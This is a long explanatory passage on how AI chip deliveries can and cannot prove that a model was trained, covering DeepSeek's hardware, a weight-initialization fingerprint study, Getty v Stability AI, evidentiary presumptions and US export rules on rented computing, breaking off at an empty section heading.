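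A small stock of chips can rule out a run much more convincingly. In 57 days, 500 H800s at perfect utilization could perform 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than V3 needed. At V3's actual utilization, they would have taken about 232 days to train it. If a company released a model of V3's size two months after receiving its first and only delivery of 500 such chips, it must have used other chips for at least part of the work.

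This argument requires an estimate of the model's training compute, and the model's quality is a poor guide to that. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed similarly or worse but took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s to train, 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. An analyst who estimated V3's hardware from its test scores could have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding more than 20,000 chips.

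### The Blackwell allegations

The suspicions about DeepSeek's next major model, V4, concerned both the type and the number of chips. The type mattered because exporting Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China requires a US license.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized a December 2025 report by the technology publication The Information. The report's unnamed sources said smugglers installed Blackwell servers in data centers outside China, waited for the equipment makers to inspect them, then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea seemed far-fetched, though it would pursue any tip. According to PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?*, DeepSeek denied using Blackwells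 and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

In February 2026, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported a more specific allegation from a senior Trump administration official, who said DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. China's embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the allegation itself.

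The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. That prediction may have been reasonable, but it makes the allegation harder to test. Finding no trace of Blackwells in V4 would not have shown whether DeepSeek had removed the signs or had never used the chips.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April, accounts of its training conflicted. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. In early May, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, surveyed the documentation of its 4,000 most popular models and found no disclosure of Ascend training in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia chips and adapted it to run on Huawei's. ChinaTalk thought the company was limited to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips.

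### A trace in the published model

The best public evidence came in November 2026 from models that Chinese companies had published. An independent group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined them in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training, the developer's software fills the model's parameters with random values generated from a number called a seed. The chip divides this job among its processor cores, so the seed, the number of cores and the way the software divides the work determine which value each parameter gets. Training changes the parameters but leaves faint traces of their starting values. The researchers generated starting values for many combinations of seed and hardware layout and looked for the combination whose values best matched each published model.

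V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, matched chips with 148 cores, either Nvidia's B200 or B300. V4-Pro matched chips with 152 cores, either the GB200 or GB300. All four chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek-V3 matched the Hopper generation, which is consistent with its technical report.

These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. The group tried about 6 trillion combinations, enough for the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models it identified ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The researchers also reproduced V4-Flash's pattern on a physical Blackwell chip. The only alternative they could find was specially configured AMD hardware, which they ruled out for V4-Flash and thought very unlikely for V4-Pro.

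In another test, on 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware, the method gave the right answer every time. That result alone is compatible with an error rate as high as 12%, so the statistical strength of the individual matches matters more.

The trace is limited evidence because generating the starting values takes very little computing compared with the training that follows. A company could generate them on a few Blackwells and do the rest of the work on other chips. That would be an odd plan, but DeepSeek might have had reason to change hardware. ChinaTalk quotes Chinese press reports that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips, and that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. A model that started on Blackwells and moved to Huawei's Ascends for some later stage would fit both the trace and Fortune's account.

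The opposite error is also possible, because if a developer started a model on Hoppers and later continued its training on Blackwells, most of the published parameters would still match Hoppers. The group found something like this in Kimi K2.7-Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of its parameters are from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300.

Unemployment Labs says the trace "supports, without proving" the conclusion that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, and that it doesn't establish where the chips were, how the company got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The finding supports the official's claim about the type of chip, because the researchers worked from the published parameters and not from the same unnamed sources, but it doesn't support the claim about Inner Mongolia.

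The group also used the hardware formula in reverse to estimate how many chips each model needed. It divided the training compute by one chip's speed at 35% utilization and by an assumed training time, usually two to three months. Its best estimate for V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. For V3, the same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

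Even so, these numbers are uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* notes that the researchers are not confident in them, because the parameters contain no information about how long a run took. Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*, reports a total of about 12,000 chips for five training runs, but the best estimates in the researchers' table add up to between 6,600 and 9,250.

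The trace connects the model to a type of chip but not to particular machines. A delivery record for 2,000 Blackwells would complement it well by connecting particular machines to a recipient, although it wouldn't show which model they trained. If the dates also fitted, a reasonable analyst would think it likely that those chips trained V4-Pro. If the company had 20,000 Blackwells, however, it would again be unclear which ones it used.

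### The recipient and the developer

DeepSeek's history also illustrates the last step, which is to show that the run was done for the alleged party. According to Patel and colleagues, High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions, and did not set up DeepSeek until May 2023. An investigator reading the 2021 delivery papers would have found a hedge fund that used AI for trading, not DeepSeek.

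The same problem arises when a company buys chips through a subsidiary in another country. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that US officials thought Chinese companies might have acquired Blackwell chips this way. The delivery receipt would then show the overseas subsidiary's name, while the developer could be its parent in China.

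Rented chips are harder to trace to a developer because a contract may be the only link between the developer and the chips' owner. In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips and planned to take the finished model home.

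If each server held eight chips, the company was renting about 2,400, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. With chips as fast as H800s and the same utilization, it could have repeated the V3 run in about 48 days. Yet the shipping records for those servers would have led investigators to a Malaysian data center or its supplier rather than to the company. The finished model would have been no easier to trace when it was moved out of the data center, because at one byte per parameter, a model the size of V3 takes up 671 gigabytes and fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

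Larger companies have reportedly done the same on a bigger scale. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, typically leased from owners outside China. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells, worth more than $2.5 billion, were going into Malaysian facilities for ByteDance's use. According to Barik, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

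Chips rented abroad could also account for the trace in DeepSeek's V4. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, notes that the Blackwells may have been in an offshore data center, in which case the company may not have broken export law. The Financial Times had described DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models within China, but that report predates V4. The chips' location matters a great deal for any prosecution because, according to The Vanguard USA, Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwells abroad legally in mid-November 2026. To identify which chips trained the model, one needs the location only to know where to look for records.

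A cloud rental bill is usually better evidence than a delivery receipt because it names the customer and normally gives the number of chips and the hours, the two terms of the formula that shipping records can't supply. The customer could still have used the time for inference or resold it. Investigators would also want the cloud company's account records to see who logged in and submitted the jobs.

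The earlier chain calculation used a probability of 80% for the claim that the run was done for the accused party. That is too high if the accused party is a cloud company and the only evidence against it is that it received the chips, because its customers probably did most of the training on them. With 30% instead, the probability of the whole accusation drops from 18% to about 7%.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

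A case can fail because it is unclear where a model was trained, even when everyone agrees on the model and the developer. Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. Getty claimed, among other things, that Stability had downloaded and stored its photographs on servers or computers in the UK while developing and training the model (DLA Piper, 2025). The claim depended on location because UK copyright law covers copying in the UK.

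Getty had no record showing that the training took place in the UK. Bird & Bird, which represented Stability, says Getty asked the court to infer it from facts including that Stability was registered as a UK company and employed developers in the country. Stability asked the court to dismiss the claim early, arguing that there was no initial evidence of training in the UK, but in 2023 the court let the claim continue.

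Getty did not detail its case on where the training took place until seven weeks before the trial, when it asked to add a 28-page document on development and training. In May 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Stability that this was a very late amendment. Getty dropped the claim during the trial, which began in June, and Tobitt (2025) reports that it admitted having no evidence that the training took place in the UK. TechCrunch's *Getty drops key copyright claims against Stability AI, but UK lawsuit continues* adds that Getty's lawyers cited weak evidence and a lack of knowledgeable witnesses from Stability.

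In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (November 4, 2025), the High Court therefore did not have to decide where Stability had trained the model. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy". Getty lost on that too. In December 2025 it received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", but the appeal would not reopen where the training happened.

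Getty inferred where Stability trained its model from the location of the company's office and staff. Their location makes it somewhat more likely that the computing is nearby, but a developer in London can start a training job in Virginia from a laptop. The inference was strong enough for the claim to proceed in 2023, before Stability had disclosed its documents, but far too weak to win at trial. If Stability rented its computing, the supplier's bills would probably have shown the region where the servers were, so a claimant in Getty's position should ask for those bills at the start of the case.

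## What the law presumes from delivery

Getty could not rely on a legal presumption to support its claim about where Stability trained its model. If English law had presumed that a company with a London office trains its models there, Stability would have had to produce evidence of where its servers were.

A presumption requires a court to treat one fact (the presumed fact) as established once someone has proved another (the basic fact). A law could make delivery of AI chips the basic fact and training the presumed fact, but none of the US chip export rules does this. They presume other things, such as what kind of chip a factory has made or what a seller knew about its customer.

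### Four effects a delivery could have

California's Evidence Code distinguishes inferences, which a court may draw from the facts, from presumptions, which it must draw. Some presumptions are conclusive, so no evidence can defeat them. The others shift either the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuading the court.

Suppose a plaintiff in a civil case must show that a company trained a large model, but has proved only that the company received 10,000 accelerators. The outcome depends on the legal effect of the delivery.

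| Effect of the delivery | If the company offers no evidence | If it offers believable evidence of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | The court may find that it trained, but need not | The court weighs everything, and the plaintiff has to persuade it |
| Presumption that shifts the burden of producing evidence | The court must find that it trained | The presumption drops out, and the plaintiff has to persuade the court |
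| Presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion | The court must find that it trained | The company loses unless it shows that it probably did not train |
| Conclusive rule | The court must find that it trained | The court must still find that it trained |

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the delivery record raised the probability of training to 43%. That is below the civil standard, so with only a permitted inference, the plaintiff should lose even if the company stays silent. Under either kind of rebuttable presumption, the company would lose if it stayed silent. If the company responds and the evidence ends up evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses under a presumption that shifted only the burden of producing evidence, and the company loses under one that shifted the burden of persuasion.

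A presumption can therefore change who wins without making the presumed fact any more likely. Some presumptions exist because the presumed fact is usually true. Others put the burden on whoever has the information, or make a law easier to enforce. A presumption of training would be hard to defend on the base rates in the example, but access to information is a reasonable argument for it, because the company has its job logs and the plaintiff doesn't.

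### Rule 301 and the limits in criminal cases

Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the default for presumptions in federal civil cases. The party facing a presumption must produce evidence against it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. Congress can give a particular presumption more force by statute.

A presumption of training takes little evidence to defeat. If a data center manager testified that all 10,000 accelerators had been serving a chatbot, and a reasonable jury could believe her, her testimony would normally be enough. The judge would then stop telling jurors that they must presume training, though they could still infer it from the delivery if they found that convincing. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The plaintiff could still use the delivery record as ordinary evidence, along with any other evidence of training.

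Rule 301 doesn't apply to criminal cases, where the prosecution has to prove every element of the crime. A judge may tell jurors they can infer one fact from another, but only if the inference is reasonable. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), police found two handguns in a car with four people in it. The US Supreme Court let the jury infer that all four possessed the guns, because the jurors were free to reject the inference and it made sense on those facts.

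A federal law presumed that if someone convicted of a violent crime had a gun, they had received it in interstate commerce after the law took effect. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down the presumption because the person might just as well have bought the gun locally or years before. A criminal law that presumed training from possession of accelerators would face a similar objection, because many companies have accelerators for other work.

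### How shipping papers get into evidence

An invoice or waybill is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that its contents are true, because its author wrote it outside the courtroom. Rule 803(6) admits it as a business record if someone with knowledge made it or supplied the information at or near the time of the event, the business kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records was the business's regular practice. A custodian, another qualified witness or a written certificate must establish these conditions. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

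A business's records may not be admissible to prove information that came from outside the business. In *United States v. Vigneau* (1999), prosecutors wanted to use Western Union forms to show who had sent certain money transfers. Western Union routinely kept the forms, but the senders had supplied their own names and there was no evidence that the clerks had checked them. A federal appeals court held that the forms were not admissible to prove who the senders were.

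The rule also doesn't make a buyer's end-use statement in a server distributor's files admissible as proof of the buyer's plans. It does cover the distributor's own entries, such as the date and the number of servers shipped. If the buyer is a party to the case, its opponent can usually offer the statement against it under a separate rule on parties' own statements.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railroad's crash report as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. The alleged warehouse count in Thailand could be untrustworthy for a different reason. Even if an auditor recorded it that day as part of regular compliance work, a court could exclude it if the evidence showed that someone had staged the stock.

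Courts can also admit a scheduler's job log under Rule 803(6). Readings that a power meter records automatically are often not hearsay, because no person made the statement. A plaintiff who can get a shipping record into evidence can therefore often also introduce job logs and meter readings, which are much better evidence of training, if somebody kept them. BIS can introduce these records even more easily in penalty hearings before an administrative law judge, because those hearings don't follow the courtroom rules of evidence.

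### Mail, freight and receipt

The best-known delivery presumption is the mailbox rule. In *Rosenthal v. Walker* (1884), the Supreme Court explained that a properly addressed letter, once posted, is presumed to have reached the addressee in the usual time, because postal workers normally do their job. If the addressee denies receiving it, the court weighs the denial with the other circumstances. California's version shifts only the burden of producing evidence.

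Under the mailbox rule, proof that an item was mailed raises a presumption that the recipient received it, but not that they used it. For example, proof that someone mailed a recipe book does not raise a presumption that the recipient cooked from it.

Freight law is more detailed but has the same limit. Under the US Carriage of Goods by Sea Act, a bill of lading is prima facie evidence that the carrier received the goods as described, which establishes the fact unless someone contradicts it. If the recipient removes the goods without giving written notice of a loss, that is prima facie evidence that the carrier delivered them. Most accelerators travel by air, where the Montreal Convention usually applies. The number of packages and their weight on an air waybill are prima facie evidence, but a statement of the quantity of goods counts against the carrier only if the carrier checked it in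 the shipper's presence and the waybill records the check.

The waybill for the 125 servers in the Malaysian example would be prima facie evidence that the airline accepted 125 crates. It would not normally create a presumption against the airline that each crate held a server with eight H100s. These rules exist to settle who pays for lost or damaged cargo, which doesn't depend on what the recipient did with the cargo.

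California law also presumes that people own the things they possess. A delivery record could therefore help establish ownership as well as receipt, but not use.

### California's presumption of use

Tax law can presume use from delivery. California charges a use tax on the storage, use or other consumption of goods in the state, mainly to tax purchases on which nobody paid sales tax. Section 6241 of its Revenue and Taxation Code presumes that goods sold for delivery in California are sold for storage, use or other consumption there until someone establishes the contrary. The seller has the burden of proof unless it takes a resale certificate from the buyer.

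Section 6247 goes further when a retailer delivers goods outside California to a buyer it knows to be a California resident. The law then presumes both that the buyer bought the goods for use in California and that the buyer used, stored or consumed them there. A signed statement that the goods were for use at a named place outside the state, or other satisfactory evidence, can rebut this presumption.

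These provisions give an accuser little basis for presuming that delivered AI chips were used for training, because they depend on a very broad definition of use. In the tax code, "use" includes exercising almost any right of an owner over the goods, and "storage" includes keeping them in the state for most purposes other than resale or later use elsewhere. A company that left 125 servers in their crates in a Fresno warehouse could owe the tax. Little has to happen after delivery for goods to count as used, whereas a presumption of training would have to cover every step from connecting the power to updating a model's parameters.

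California requires more evidence for vehicles, vessels and aircraft bought elsewhere. The presumption can apply if one enters the state within 12 months of purchase and spends more than half of its first 12 months there. To show this, the tax authority needs evidence of what happened after delivery, such as a boat's mooring records.

### What the chip export rules presume

The rules below apply to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran. This section calls them restricted companies. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer it from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts.

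| Rule | What has to be shown | What follows | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry rule (January 2025, amended November 2026) | A chip factory or packaging company exports a logic chip made with an advanced process | BIS presumes that it is a restricted data center chip | An approved or authorized designer or, for some designers, a confirmed low transistor count |
| BIS statement on training (May 2025) | The seller knows that the chips will train models for restricted companies, and that the models will have certain military uses | The sale may need a license | Lack of knowledge after proper checks, or a license |
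| Section 744.23 | A restricted company buys the chips, or uses more than 50% of a data center's computing remotely | BIS treats the export as being for that company, so it needs a license | A smaller share, or a license |
| Section 744.24 | The seller knows that a data center will give restricted companies more than 12,000,000 TPP | The export needs a license | Less computing, use only for commercial recommendations, or a license |
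| Note 3 to section 744.24 | The data center can't or won't supply enough information about its customers | BIS presumes that the seller has knowledge | Resolving the doubt before shipping |
| Five-country rule (November 2026) | The chips are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The export needs a license | A recipient with a US headquarters or parent, or a license |

Only the foundry rule and Note 3 contain presumptions of fact. The other rules set conditions for needing a license. The five-country rule is the only one that requires a license based on delivery to a place alone. WilmerHale points out that it applies regardless of how the recipient will use the chips, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by proving that the chips will never be used for training. BIS justifies the rule by where the chips may end up, since those sent to the five countries could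 be diverted.

Export lawyers also speak of a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS expects to refuse a license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. This is a policy for reviewing license applications, not a presumption of fact. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. Neither policy establishes what a buyer did with chips it already has.

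Some other areas of law go further. They include presumptions about forced labor and the capabilities of large models, and some proposals would add one about the use of copyrighted works in training.

### The foundry rule

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and often can't tell how powerful the finished product will be. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file, and that the file itself can be hard to interpret. A customer can also send an unfinished chip to a separate packaging company, which combines it with other parts into a product that exceeds the export limits.

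Before 2025, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in accelerators, as a red flag. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have someone else complete it.

The 2025 rule starts instead from a fact that the foundry can verify, the manufacturing process. If a logic chip comes from an advanced process (roughly the 16-nanometer generation or later), BIS presumes that it falls in export category 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centers. A modern phone processor meets that description too. The rule therefore needs easy ways out, and it originally had three:

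- The chip's designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has put it on a list, or "authorized", meaning that it meets set criteria.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit, initially 30 billion.
- An approved packaging company gives the same confirmation.

Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) calls the measure the "Presumption rule" and describes the presumption as rebuttable. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so it could not qualify under the transistor-count routes.

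In November 2026, BIS barred many chip designers from using the two routes based on transistor counts. According to National Law Review, the change affects designers that have a location or ultimate parent in several groups of countries of concern, or in the five countries that now need their own licenses. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized, however small their chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that designers headquartered in some friendly countries, notably Israel, can't qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

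BIS has good reason to make the designer answer, because the designer knows what it designed and the foundry may not. But the presumption concerns the type of chip. Even if nobody rebuts it, it establishes only that a chip suitable for a data center left a factory, which is less than an ordinary H100 delivery record shows.

### The May 2025 statement on training

In May 2025, BIS updated its earlier advisory opinions with a policy statement on training itself (BIS 2025). BIS warned that a license may be necessary when someone exports advanced chips to a cloud provider knowing that the provider will use them to train models for restricted parties, when a provider that already has chips transfers them for that purpose, or when an American gives support or services that may assist such training.

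In each case, a second condition is that the seller or helper knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by military intelligence. A company that knew its chips would train a Chinese shopping assistant would not meet that condition.

In the statement, BIS told companies how it reads the "catch-all" controls already in its regulations, which require licenses for ordinary goods with certain dangerous uses. The statement did not create a new offense or a presumption. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training such models, even if they had broken no export rule.

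Guidance issued the same day lists red flags for sellers, including a customer that bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 restrictions, a delivery or installation address that nobody will disclose, and a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment. OBON allegedly lacked the power to run what it bought, which would closely fit the last of these. A red flag obliges the seller to investigate. If the seller ignores several and ships anyway, officials can infer knowledge from its conscious disregard of the facts.

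Power and address checks are better at detecting chip diversion than at detecting model training. A data center with a published address and 100 megawatts of spare power capacity would pass both checks and be well suited to training a model.

### Section 744.23 and half of a data center

Section 744.23 was the main rule on chips for restricted companies before November 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 17, 2023, the section has required a license for advanced chips going to these companies, even when the recipient is outside the restricted countries. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

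The difficult case is a company that only rents computing and takes delivery of no chips. BIS now maintains that the section also applies when a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center, which it defines as using more than 50% of the total computing. Above that share, the law treats the export as if it were for the renter. To rebut this presumption, the operator has to show that the share was 50% or less. Unlike with most presumptions, evidence that the renter did something harmless does not rebut it.

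A delivery record supplies the denominator of that fraction, the total number of chips. The numerator has to come from rental contracts or bills.

### Section 744.24 and 12,000,000 TPP

Section 744.24, which took effect on November 19, 2026, replaces the share with a quantity. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world is giving or will give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to only about 330 of Nvidia's B200s.

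The two sections cover different arrangements. The Malaysian order of 1,000 H100s needs a license in any case, because Malaysia is one of the five countries, so this table uses hypothetical data centers in Japan.

| H100s rented to a restricted company | Share of the data center | TPP | Section 744.23 | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 6.3 million | No license | No license |
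| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 11.1 million | License | No license |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 12.7 million | License | License |
| 1,000 of 10,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | No license | License |

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads, so splitting the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep them under the limit. Two linked sites that each rent out 400 H100s would exceed it together.

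The threshold measures the chips' combined speed but not how long they run. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about ten times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a month, but only the 800 exceed 12,000,000 TPP. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, the 700 chips could repeat that training run in under six months. A company that stays below the threshold may therefore still have trained a substantial model.

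BIS describes the threshold as a level of computing that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. BIS did not have to separate the two, because the rule restricts both. The rule's only exemption by use is for commercial recommendation systems, and it depends on what the system does. Training a recommendation model for an online shop could qualify, but running a chatbot that writes new text could not.

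Actual training matters in one part of the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a license is also required when remote access is used to train or supply models that go to restricted companies. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a Chinese customer, this part covers the arrangement. To apply it, BIS would need evidence of what the company was doing for its customer.

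The rule also applies after the chips arrive. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center that starts giving restricted companies computing power above the threshold needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Suppliers of chips that didn't need a license have to warn recipients about these requirements. The warnings should help investigators later, because an operator that received one can hardly claim it didn't know the rule.

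### When a data center won't name its customers

Sellers rarely know who will rent the chips they sell. Note 3 to Section 744.24 addresses this, and is the closest chip export law comes to a presumption about use. It requires the seller to ask a foreign data center whether its customers are restricted companies. Jones Day explains that if the data center will not or cannot provide enough information to check, that is a warning sign that presumptively establishes the seller's "knowledge" unless the seller resolves it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells suppliers that without the information, "you are presumed to know of a prohibited end use."

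Here the law presumes that the seller had certain knowledge when the data center fails to answer questions. A data center that answers every question can receive 10,000 chips without triggering the presumption.

A data center's silence may be rather weak evidence that it serves restricted companies. Cloud providers often promise customers confidentiality, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the information they now need. If 60% of data centers with restricted customers refused to answer, and 30% of the others, a refusal would only double the odds that a data center had restricted customers. The better argument for Note 3 is practical. The data center knows its customers, the seller can refuse to ship until it gets an answer, and without the presumption a seller would be safer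 not asking.

The presumption's weight depends on the setting. A seller deciding whether to ship has to treat it as nearly conclusive, because the seller must first resolve the doubt or apply for a license. In a civil penalty case, the seller could try to show that it resolved the doubt, perhaps with ownership records from another source. In a criminal trial, the judge could not tell jurors that they must find knowledge because a data center didn't reply to an email. Jurors could still infer knowledge if, for example, the seller had also helped to hide the customer's name.

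National Law Review adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the checks that data centers make on their customers. These could be the most valuable records in the file for working out who used a shipment.

Whether a seller violates section 744.24 depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction, not on whether any training happened. If a seller ships 1,000 H100s knowing that a restricted company will rent them all, it has broken the rule even if a fire destroys the data center before anyone switches the chips on. A later penalty, like Hsu's smuggling plea, would not establish what anyone did with the chips. And if a seller made proper checks and was deceived, proof that the chips trained a Chinese company's model would not show that the seller knew.

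### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS's authority to regulate rented computing is contested. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships nothing to its user.

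The government responds that remote access gives restricted companies much of what a shipment would. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the new rule brings protections for remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments, so that companies can't avoid those controls by using data centers in third countries. It calls the change "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule itself. Cases of Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia suggest that the concern is realistic, since a few months of access to somebody else's cluster can be as good as owning one for training a model.

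However, BIS has only the powers Congress gave it, whatever the policy arguments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and transfers of goods within a foreign country, and defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user. BIS relies on that definition. If a data center switches its chips from serving a Japanese bank to serving a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are.

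WilmerHale doubts that this is enough for every part of the rule. The firm notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the agency's authority to cover access through the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* also describes a perceived gap in BIS's powers that helped the bill pass the House. The bill has not become law. BIS's support for it is some evidence that the 2018 law doesn't already grant this authority, but it doesn't settle the question, because an agency may support a bill to put a power it believes it has beyond dispute.

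The government's position is strongest for new exports, because a condition on what a buyer will do with American goods is an ordinary export control. It is weaker for chips already abroad, where the rule requires a foreign operator to get permission before it sells a service to a foreign customer. Suing over the rule would be hard, since the 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging regulations in court. A company might have to wait until BIS tried to penalize it, then challenge the rule in its defense.

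Lawyers for the industry object even more to BIS's assertion, made when it announced section 744.24, that section 744.23 already covered restricted companies that used most of a data center remotely. BIS urges companies that broke that earlier requirement to disclose it voluntarily. National Law Review calls this retroactive. The October 2023 wording covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly include computing delivered as a service, and companies built data centers in Southeast Asia on the understanding that renting was allowed. Morrison Foerster describes the agency's assertions as "contestable".

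The May 2025 statement gives the companies another argument. BIS warned cloud providers about training only where the models had certain military uses, which is odd if any data center that served mainly Chinese customers had already needed a license. BIS could reply that the statement was not redundant because it also covered customers with less than half of a data center. Even so, courts are reluctant to let an agency punish conduct it had not clearly prohibited. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on indecency after their programs aired.

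The 12,000,000 TPP threshold has also drawn complaints. WilmerHale calls it notably low, less than half the limit for small orders that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have exempted from licensing. A low threshold catches more companies that never train a large model. BIS can defend it by arguing that linked sites and successive rentals add up.

If BIS's reading of section 744.23 prevails, delivery records from 2023 to 2026 could become evidence of violations that few people suspected at the time. Investigators would use the number of chips delivered to a data center in Johor or Jakarta, along with its rental bills, to calculate whether a restricted company had used more than half of the chips. They would not need to find out whether the company had trained anything.

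## How a presumption of training use can be rebutted

No US export rule presumes that delivered chips were used for training, but a government, a treaty body or an opponent in court may still cite an operator's delivery records to accuse it of training a model. The accusation depends on all six claims between delivery and a trained model, so the operator needs to defeat only one. The best one to contest is usually a claim on which an outsider, such as an electricity company, holds records that support the operator.

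### Answers about the chips

The simplest rebuttal is that the chips never arrived. An operator that bought nothing can produce the supplier's accounts and its own bank statements, although the statements prove little if a parent company could have paid. If the chips disappeared in transit, the operator probably complained to the carrier and claimed on its insurance. The insurer's file is good evidence because the insurer had a financial reason to investigate the loss.

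An operator that says it resold the chips needs a resale invoice, the new buyer's receipt and serial numbers that match the original packing list. Without the serial numbers, it may have sold different chips. The sale must also predate the alleged training, so a sale in August does not rebut a claim about training in May. If the buyer is a sister company, the chips may never have moved. An operator that admits selling restricted chips to a buyer in China may be confessing to an export offense, which makes its account more believable because few companies would invent a story that incriminates them.

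If the chips arrived but never ran, the electricity company's records should show it. A site with 8,192 H100s has 1,024 eight-chip servers, which draw about 10 megawatts at full load before cooling. If the site averaged 1 megawatt over a month, it could not have kept more than about a tenth of the servers fully busy throughout. A monthly bill is enough to check this, though an investigator would still want to know whether the site had generators or a second power connection.

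### Answers about the work

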